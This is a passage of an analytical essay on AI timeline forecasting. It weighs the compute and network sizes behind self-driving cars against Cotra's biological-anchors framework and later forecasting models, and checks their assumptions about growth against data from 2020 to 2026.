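The cost of the work around a final run also affects Cotra's argument about what companies could have afforded in 2020. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a billion-dollar run would have come with about $10 billion of R&D compute. A company would have needed much more confidence in the result to spend that, so the fact that none tried is weaker evidence that such a run would have failed.

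## Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

Unlike the large AI companies, developers of self-driving cars usually don't report what they spend on compute. In a 2020 exchange in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Vaniver gave these developers as an example of heavy spending without success. The reply included a guess that their networks were at least a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Later evidence makes it possible to check both claims, but it covers total spending and research models much better than the networks that drive the cars.

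### What the companies spent

By early 2020, 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on fully self-driving cars, according to Efrati's *Money Pit*. Half of that came from Uber, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo. Claims Journal (2022) later put the industry's total at around $75 billion, including suppliers.

Cruise's costs are the best documented because General Motors reported them to its shareholders. The Alpena News (2024) reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million. Cruise spent $728 million in 2018, according to TechCentral's *Uber has spent more than $1-billion on driverless cars* (2019). S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reports that General Motors was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise by late 2024.

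Uber told investors that its self-driving unit spent $1.07 billion on research and development from 2016 to 2018. That figure also covers other projects, such as a flying car. But Motor Finance Online cites a press estimate of $2 billion over roughly the same period, so even the totals may be wrong by a factor of two.

Waymo has said only that it spent far more than $1 billion on research and development, according to The Information. World Journal's *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬* reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, including an estimated $13 billion from Alphabet. That money will also pay for cars and expansion into new cities. Tesla's accounts combine spending on driving software with its other research spending.

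None of these figures separates spending on staff, vehicles, mapping, testing and compute, though rough bounds are possible for some of them. Uber had built 250 self-driving vehicles by 2019. Even at an assumed $200,000 each, they would have cost $50 million, or 5% of its reported spending. Most of the rest probably went to staff.

The totals do not rule out large training runs. If Waymo, Cruise and Uber had put 1% of their combined $8 billion into compute for training, they could have paid for 80 runs the size of AlphaStar's. Finding out whether they trained large networks requires checking the size of the networks directly.

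### Estimates for Tesla

In 2021, a forum user asked how many parameters the networks in a Tesla had, to within a factor of ten. Another user answered "maybe 119m". The estimate was based on a 2019 blog post's claim that Tesla's network had five times as many parameters as Inception, an image-recognition network. One version of Inception has 23.9 million parameters, which gives about 119 million for Tesla's network.

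The estimate is weak because the person who made it did not know which version of Inception the post meant, and because the post was already two years old and predicted that Tesla's networks would keep growing. If the estimate is roughly right, Tesla's network was about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-3. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the 2020 guess would still be correct.

Tesla has since enlarged its networks. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that version 15 of Tesla's driving software has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, but gives no absolute number. Version 15 would have about 1.2 billion parameters if the earlier versions were the same size as the 2019 network, which had 119 million, but they may well have been larger.

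### Waymo's scaling study

Much better evidence comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), in which Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo repeated the Chinchilla experiment for driving. They trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets.

Their models receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users over five seconds, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. They use this to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The researchers divided each path into small movements and gave each kind of movement its own token, so the model predicts a path one token at a time, much as a language model predicts text. The models do not process camera images. A complete driving system also needs networks that recognise objects, and the study does not cover the size of those networks.

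The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, cut into 30-second clips. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.63, and the best number of training examples as compute to the power of 0.44. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples, whereas for language both should be about 3.2 times as large.

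For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which is the most important result for the 2020 dispute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the driving model is smaller because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to learn the rare situations, and because driving seems to require less stored knowledge than language does.

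These results suggest how large a driving model a car company would have built if it had used as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The study's largest budget was a little over 10^20 FLOP, judging by the researchers' description of their runs. At 10^20 FLOP, the 20-token rule gives a language model of 913 million parameters, so the best driving model would have about 18 million. GPT-3's training took 3,150 times as much compute. Since the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.63, the driving model would be 160 times larger, with about 2.9 billion parameters, or 1.5 to 5.6 billion given the reported uncertainty in the exponent.

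This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it suggests that a company could have matched GPT-3's compute and still have built a network about 60 times smaller. The company would need something like a hundred times as much driving data. A forecaster who relied on the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which works tolerably for large language models, would have been badly wrong here.

The study also suggests that collecting the data cost far more than the compute. At the 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar used earlier, a run of 10^20 FLOP costs about $140, though the real cost may have been ten times higher because small models use chips inefficiently. If safety drivers earned $30 an hour, 447,000 hours of driving cost about $13 million in wages, not including the cars.

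Watching other traffic may provide cheaper data. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, the models learned to predict the behavior of Waymo's own cars. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstration by Waymo's drivers.

### Whether larger models drive better

A model that predicts traffic well might still drive badly, because its small mistakes put it in situations missing from its training data. Several earlier studies found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. But those studies compared models with different designs and training goals, so the Waymo team varied only the scale.

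They gave each model a route and let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute rose, roughly following a power law with a constant added:

failures = K + a × compute^(−b)

The constant K represents failures that would remain however much compute the developer used. Baniodeh and colleagues also needed a constant to fit the models' prediction loss, and they are not sure what causes it. Part of the cause may be that some of what drivers do is impossible to predict, but they suspect the main causes are limited data, overlapping examples and the basic description of the scene. If so, a company would have to improve its data and sensing as well as enlarge its models. In a smaller study they cite, other researchers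 found that their largest models overfitted and warned against scaling beyond a certain point.

### Why the network in the car stays small

A self-driving car has to react within a fraction of a second, using an onboard computer that runs on the car's battery, whereas a language model can take several seconds to answer.

Waymo's simulator shows how demanding this is. Ten times a second, the model read 673 tokens describing the scene and generated 128 possible plans. A plan of 11 seconds takes 22 tokens. Allowing for the way the model divides its parameters between reading and planning, each new decision takes about 3,800 operations per parameter. Tesla's car computer could perform about 144 trillion operations per second at the time of the 2021 estimate. If it had run this kind of model, the load would have been:

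| Parameters | Operations per second | Share of the computer's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 118 million (largest in Waymo's study) | 4.5 trillion | 3% |
| 1.75 billion (a hundredth of GPT-3) | 66 trillion | 46% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 6,600 trillion | 46 times the peak |

Computers do not reach their peak speed in practice, and the car's other networks also use some of its computing capacity. A deployed system might need less compute if it considered fewer than 128 plans. Even so, the car could not have run a network the size of GPT-3, though one with a billion parameters might just have been small enough.

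Adding chips costs money and reduces the car's range. According to one forum calculation, Tesla's chip drew 36 watts, which would use about 0.65% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery over ten hours of driving. Ten such chips would use 6.5%, and a hundred would use 65%.

A developer with spare computing power can have a small model generate more candidate paths instead of installing a larger one. Baniodeh and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 8 to 1,024. More candidates improved the predictions, but beyond some point for each model, a larger model made better use of the same compute.

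Tesla has told owners of cars with its older HW3 computer that the hardware cannot support unsupervised driving, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). This is some evidence that the networks of 2020 were too small for Tesla's camera-only approach, but it is not conclusive, because Tesla changed much else in its software as it enlarged the networks.

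### Larger models outside the car

The network in the car may be smaller than other models the company trained to develop it. A developer can train a large model in a data centre, where speed and power matter less, and use it to label the small network's training examples. It can also train the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs, which is called distillation. In 2021, forum users raised this point about the 119 million figure, saying that Tesla trained much larger models to label data and supervise the networks in its cars.

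In *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Waymo researchers adapted Google's Gemini, a general model that handles text and images, to take in camera images and write out the car's path as text. To teach the adapted model to explain its decisions, they had Gemini models write descriptions of road scenes and of how other road users were behaving, with no extra work by human labellers.

EMMA matched or beat earlier systems on public tests of planning. But Hwang and colleagues say it is hard to use in real cars, partly because it needs more compute and cannot combine camera images with data from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light).

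Large labelling models further weaken the link between training compute and the size of the finished network, because a company that uses them may spend a lot on compute and still put a small network in its cars. The amount of compute the car companies used in 2020 is also unknown, because none of them has published the size of the labelling models it had then. EMMA is not evidence about that period, since it is built on Gemini, which did not yet exist.

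### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo has offered driverless rides in 13 US metropolitan areas since 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). According to the state regulator's data, it completed 1.53 million rides in California alone that month, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's cars still depend on people to some extent. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped a car about once every 200 miles in California. Waymo had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger, which makes the service more expensive to run.

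Tesla's service is newer and much smaller. It operates without a supervisor in the car in Miami, Orlando, Tampa and five Texas cities, but California still requires a safety driver. In October, UA.News reported that Tesla's zones covered only parts of cities and that its cars mostly avoided highways. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) gives the latest Texas registration figures, though not every registered car carries passengers.

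| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven without a human driver or supervisor in the car | over 200 million | nearly 2 million by the end of September |
| Vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, November | 1,321 | 1,507 |

Waymo's fleet in California covers two million miles in less than six days. Tesla plans to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, at first only in the zones where its own service operates.

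Cruise no longer exists as a robotaxi company. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. General Motors' finance chief said the main reason was the time and money still needed to launch and run a robotaxi business. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit.

### Size, data, sensors and testing

If network size had been the main obstacle, the company with the largest networks would probably have succeeded first. Outsiders cannot check this, because neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes the sizes of the networks in its cars. But the companies differ in other ways that could explain Waymo's lead. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, makes detailed maps of the areas it serves, and has remote staff to help its cars. Tesla can collect far more driving data from its customers' cars, so more data alone was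 evidently not enough.

Cruise's failure is hardly evidence about neural networks. Cruise failed because of an accident and the cost of running a taxi business, and a company with much larger models could have had either problem.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, attributes the long delay to reliability. He recalls a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. In his account, going from a system that works 90% of the time to one that works 99% of the time takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Much of that work is finding rare situations and testing the system on them, which requires cars, drivers and time more than large networks.

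The results from Waymo's simulator fit part of this account. Under a power law, every tenfold reduction in avoidable failures requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and more compute does not reduce the constant K. Larger training runs therefore help, but a company that relied only on them would eventually stop improving.

### Who was right in 2020

Vaniver was right that car companies had spent far more than AlphaStar's training cost and had not yet replaced human drivers. But an argument built on this example works only if the spending bought large networks, and the available evidence favours the reply's guess that it did not. The 2021 estimate for Tesla and the largest model in Waymo's study are both more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. Neither company has confirmed using a network of that size in its cars, so the guess is probably right but unproven.

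Another question in the reply was whether the money had gone to something other than large networks, such as researchers' salaries. Networks this small cost little to train, so most of the money probably did go elsewhere, unless the companies were also training very large models to label their data.

Waymo's results suggest that a much larger network would have needed far more data to be worth training, and such a network could not have run in a car. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that larger networks would have solved driving by 2020.

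The case also bears on Cotra's "efficient markets" argument, though neither commenter raised this. If networks of about a billion parameters are enough for driving, then large companies could easily have afforded to train them in 2020. They knew how valuable the product would be, and dozens of them were trying to build it, but a widely available service still took years longer. The absence of a valuable product is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that companies lacked the necessary compute. How far this applies to a transformative model depends on how much of its work must be as reliable as driving, since a company can sell a program that drafts letters even if it makes far more mistakes than a safe driver.

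## How forecasting models handled these quantities, and how they fared

Most people who build forecasting models estimate how much computation a transformative system would need, then estimate when someone could buy it. They seldom start from an industry's total spending, as the argument about cars did. Their models differ in how many categories of spending they separate.

### Cotra's formula

Nobody had built the model whose training compute Cotra wanted to estimate, so she split the quantity into parts:

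training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. The part in brackets is the number of data points that training requires, each of them one such stretch of experience. It grows with the number of parameters P, and Cotra set the exponent α at about 0.8.

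She estimated the number of parameters, P, from F, the FLOP a model does per subjective second. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and she expected a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, based on how fast people talk, read and react. Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so a model that does 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

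If a model of this size needs 10^13 data points, the result depends on the horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. The table uses the logarithmic midpoint of each of her three horizon ranges.

| Horizon | Middle value | Training compute (FLOP) | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 3 × 10^30 | 10 million years |
| Medium | 9 hours | 3 × 10^33 | 10 billion years |
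| Long | 1 year | 3 × 10^36 | 10 trillion years |

Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values, and her own medians run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

The formula treats model size and training compute as separate quantities but links them. A model with ten times as many parameters does ten times as much computation per second and needs 6.3 times as much data, so training it takes 63 times as much compute. Model size therefore grows as compute to the power of 0.56, which is close to the exponent of 0.5 that the Chinchilla experiments later found for language models and well below Kaplan's 0.73.

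The formula does not include calendar time. Ten million years of experience fit into a three-month run only if 40 million streams run in parallel at human speed, or 40,000 at a thousand times human speed. The problem is worse with long horizons, and Cotra noted that a long-horizon model would have to process thousands of inputs per second or training would take too long. Even at a thousand times human speed, a year of experience takes nine hours. If the model learned only at the end of each year of experience, it could take about a thousand training steps per calendar year, and processing 10^13 data points in that time would require batches of ten billion. The formula assumes that batches this large would still help, which depends on the critical batch size.

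Three of Cotra's hypotheses weaken the link between model size and compute. Under the Genome Anchor, the model does as much computation per second as in the table but has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The Lifetime and Evolution Anchors estimate total compute directly and don't specify model size. Cotra pointed out that a developer could use the Evolution Anchor's 10^41 FLOP to train an enormous model, a smaller one with far more data, or one that grows during training.

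### The limit on spending

To find when anyone could afford these amounts, Cotra forecast how much developers would pay for a single training run. She expected spending to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years. According to Epoch AI's summary of her framework, she capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project in mind. If that economy grows by 3% a year from its 2020 level of about $21 trillion, spending reaches the cap in the early 2040s, at about $400 billion.

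This price covers only the compute for the final run. Cotra worked out the doubling time by estimating what companies would pay for an entire project and dividing by the ratio of that total to the cost of the final run. She expected future ratios of 2 to 10. At a ratio of five, a $400 billion run would imply a $2 trillion project, or 5% of GDP. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, R&D compute alone would cost about $4 trillion. Whether the cap is realistic therefore depends on the ratio, and a forecaster who doubts that ratios will fall should lower the cap.

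A spending limit can also fail to reflect a shortage of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. At the rental price used earlier, the run would have cost only $1.4 billion. OpenAI could have afforded that, but it needed the chips for experiments and customers.

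### Davidson's split between training and running

Tom Davidson's 2023 model takes most of its training requirements from Cotra and adds a feedback loop in which AI systems that take over research tasks speed up improvements in chips and algorithms, which brings the next systems sooner. It separately tracks the share of world output spent on AI chips and the share of those chips used by the largest training run, which it limits to a tenth. Total spending can therefore rise without an equal rise in training compute.

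Davidson also separates the compute for training a system from the compute for running copies of it, and considers how far one can replace the other. A developer can often get better work from a given model by letting it compute for longer on each task. The developer described earlier had enough training chips to run 200,000 copies. If running compute replaced training compute one for one, those chips could instead run 20,000 copies that each performed like a model with ten times the training compute, or 200 that each performed like one with a thousand times as much. The first systems able to do a job would then arrive earlier, but in small numbers.

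Davidson left this trade switched off by default. A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the results were very sensitive to it and that developers would certainly make it, though the reviewer's own analysis limited the trade to about three orders of magnitude. The reviewer also would not have been shocked if a new trick involving "chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning, had brought rapid progress within a few years. The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 make exactly this trade, which supports the objection.

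Later models divide research spending too. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 has separate terms for the people and programs that write code, the compute that runs their experiments, and the compute for training. Labour and experiments together improve the algorithms, and better algorithms multiply the value of training compute. GATE, a model of AI and the economy that Epoch AI released the same year, separates investment in research from investment in chips, and divides the chips between training and running AI workers. Unlike Cotra's model, which has one number for spending, these models can represent what OpenAI did in 2025, when its R&D budget rose while its final training run shrank.

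### When total investment is the better measure

Erdil took the opposite course in 2022 and used total investment on purpose. His growth model relates the yearly increase in what AI produces, x, to everything people invest in improving AI, f, both as shares of world output:

dx/dt = r × f^(1 + B)

B measures how strongly growth accelerates. Erdil set it at about 0.5, based on a fit to the long history of the world economy. He estimated 2021 investment at $100 billion, or 0.001 of world output, and the yearly rise in AI revenue at $10 billion, or 0.0001. That gives r = 0.0001 / 0.001^1.5, or about 3.

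Once AI can do the work of improving AI, its output adds to the investment, so x + f replaces f. If all world output went into the effort from then on, the formula would reach infinity after 1 / (B × r) years, or about eight months. Erdil did not think the world could devote more than 10% to 20% of its output to AI, and his fuller calculation gave a range of months to years.

He used totals because a project benefits from work throughout its field, even if it accounts for little of the spending. OpenAI based GPT-3 on the transformer, a network design that came from Google and that OpenAI did not pay to invent. The total cost of making GPT-3 possible includes the cost of inventing the transformer, along with the salaries and failed experiments of people who never worked on GPT-3.

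The narrower measure would make the forecast worse here, because an input that covers the whole field needs a rate estimated from the whole field. If a forecaster estimated r from final runs alone, at a tenth of total investment, and then put all of world output into the formula, r would come out near 100 and the eight months would shrink to a week.

So Erdil's choice is sound for his question, which is how fast AI would improve once it does its own research. His data are weaker than his reasoning, because AI software revenue in 2021 came from many products with little connection to frontier research. He acknowledged that his figures used a very general notion of AI. His model also can't be used to work out how large a network $100 billion buys, which was the question in the exchange about cars.

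### Checking the growth rates

By 2025 there was enough data to test the assumptions about growth. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model that year, and Alexander (2026) used the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to ask why Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks too late. Some of the numbers below are calculated from others. For example, Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, which means compute per dollar grows 1.32 times a year. The last column gives each row's share of the logarithm of the total shortfall.

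| Yearly multiple | Cotra | Actual | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.32 | 1.41 | 4% |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.5 | 27% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 56% |
| All together | 2.4 | 10.7 | |

Davidson's figure for spending was 1.6, and he too left out run length and assumed slow algorithmic progress. Alexander wrote that forecasters of this school expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but its components multiply to about 2.4, and Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson. The 3.6 figure is the actual growth in compute, before any gain from algorithms.

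Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. At growth of 2.4 times a year, closing it takes 32 years from 2020, which matches Cotra's estimate of the early 2050s. Adding growth in run length shortens this to 22 years. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 16 years, and correcting everything gives 12.

By this estimate, omitting run length put the forecast off by ten years, and the error on algorithms put it off by sixteen. But the ten-year figure depends on runs getting 50% longer every year for two decades, by which point a single run would last for centuries. If the best length is about nine months, runs could only grow about sixfold from AlphaStar's 44 days. A one-time gain of that size equals two years of growth at Cotra's rate.

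### Whether Cotra really left run length out

Even two years may be too much. The actual multiples for spending, compute per dollar and run length (1.7, 1.41 and 1.5) match Epoch AI's figures for the number of chips, the speed of each chip and training time, so the comparison's "spending" seems to be the size of the cluster. Cotra instead forecast the dollars a developer pays for compute in one run. That amount already reflects run length, since renting a thousand chips for six months costs twice as much as renting them for three. By her definition, spending grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, and run length should not be counted separately.

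The 1.4 in the table is also her growth rate for spending after 2025. Before that, she expected spending on the largest training run to more than triple each year, from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion in 2025. She assumed a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so the largest run that year would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, imply that its training used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

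Cotra predicted 2025 training compute well, five years ahead, by estimating what a final run would cost. She did not need to know how developers would divide the money between more chips and more months. Dollars per final run are a good unit for forecasting training compute alone, but a forecaster who starts from chip purchases also has to consider run length.

### The error on algorithms

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 network had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months, or improving 1.7-fold a year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years, or about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers could not test their ideas directly on a transformative task. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between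 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold a year, and her choice of source accounts for the rest.

Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy goal by 2019, and efficiency seems to improve faster on hard ones. The reviewer of Davidson's model had described a mechanism that would produce this. In one study of acoustic models, which process recorded speech, transformers did not save a fixed proportion of compute compared with LSTMs, an older design. The saving grew with scale:

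LSTM compute / C₀ = (transformer compute / C₀)^1.18, where C₀ = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP

At 10^19 FLOP, an LSTM needs 1.2 times as much compute to match the transformer. At 10^23 it needs 6 times as much, and at 10^26, if the pattern holds that far, 22 times. Measurements of progress on small models will therefore underestimate progress on large ones. Cotra and Davidson both assumed that effective compute is a product of two independent numbers, which is not strictly true if the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

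The multiple of 3 is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. They scored their models on fairly easy benchmark questions, and companies' private methods may be better, so these results do not refute the multiple of 3. They suggest that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is work on data, which a company pays for out of a different budget.

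Faster growth also explains less of the change in forecasts than Alexander implies. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's own account, using those numbers moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgment that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which led him to cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That judgment is much more subjective than a measurement of growth in compute.

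All-in costs were also a problem for Crox's update. In his central scenario, a developer trains its 2027 systems in data centres that cost about $10 billion. After a reader questioned the figure, he agreed that the true cost would very likely be higher. He wrote that if a final run takes only about 5% of a company's compute budget, the model cannot show that the scenario is affordable.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had criticised the model for treating algorithmic progress and the fall in prices as fixed numbers. If the model had used distributions for them, as it did for the training requirement, its forecast would have been wider and would probably have shown how much depended on algorithms.

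### What the tournament forecasters expected

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, 80 of whom were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. About thirty of the superforecasters answered questions close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model for their answers to be used in it. Hadshar ran the model with their median answers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

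| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
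| Median date from Cotra's model | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The doubling time for spending was the largest source of the difference between the two dates, and the superforecasters were badly wrong about it. GPT-4's final training run finished in 2022 and cost about $40 million by the lowest of the earlier estimates, so a developer had probably exceeded the spending forecast for 2024 before the tournament closed. Many participants had applied a modest multiple to the current cost. Cotra had considered what a company would pay if it expected a large return, and that method was far more accurate.

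The superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress was closer than hers, though their question was about image recognition. They predicted a multiple of 1.5 a year, half the actual figure.

The price forecasts are harder to judge because the result depends on whether one uses a chip's retail price or its rental price, and its peak speed or the speed it achieves in a training run. Hadshar found that, on Epoch AI's estimate for 2023, Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' were both already wrong, and Cotra's was bound to end up closer. But the earlier figure for a rented H100, 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, is almost exactly what the superforecasters expected for 2024.

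The superforecasters did not believe these dates. Their inputs gave a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, but their median probability of transformative AI by then was 3.75%. Most of their scepticism was about Cotra's framework, not the price of chips.

### Falling loss in 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave forecasters a new data series in November 2026. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict held-out text after pretraining, on the same loss scale as the Chinchilla experiments. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8.

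In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under a power law with steady growth in compute, loss should fall ever more slowly, so steady scaling alone cannot explain the acceleration.

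A developer can lower loss with a larger model, more text, better text or a better method, so loss alone cannot show which of these changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. METR found that overall progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed within a year, and ruled out extra compute as the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI in research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public version. If that is right, forecasting models need a separate term for research labour, because AI can add to it without a matching rise in the training budget.

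Some of the acceleration may be measurement error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions that the held-out sample is small, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the curve's shape.

Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI, that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. The comparison in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* uses his figures. The capability score in those figures combines results from many benchmarks.

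| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI spent heavily on pretraining, has the lowest loss in the table but scores well below o3. A forecaster who followed only pretraining would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI between GPT-4 and late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5.

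### The low-end cut after six years

Cotra's "efficient markets" adjustment lowered the probability that transformative AI could be trained with between 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, and 10^27 FLOP. Hardly anyone had yet trained a model in that range, so the adjustment relied mostly on reasoning about what companies would have done if that much compute were enough.

On the estimate above, developers have since trained GPT-4.5 with over a thousand times as much compute as AlphaStar used. IT之家 reports that Kaplan said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them far less. These models can do many things that no model could do in 2020, and OpenAI says its newest ones have transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. None has met Cotra's test of making the economy grow ten times faster.

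The raw numbers understate the result, because she estimated how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with those algorithms. With the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured on small models, it is equivalent to about 4 × 10^27. Both are above the 10^27 at which she stopped cutting. A forecaster who repeated her exercise today would have grounds to cut further, and would remove much of the Lifetime Anchor.

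There are two reasons to cut less than that. A new model takes time to spread through the economy, so one finished this year would hardly show up in growth figures yet. The evidence also covers only models that the public can use, and according to Rodriguez, METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that are better than any the public has seen.
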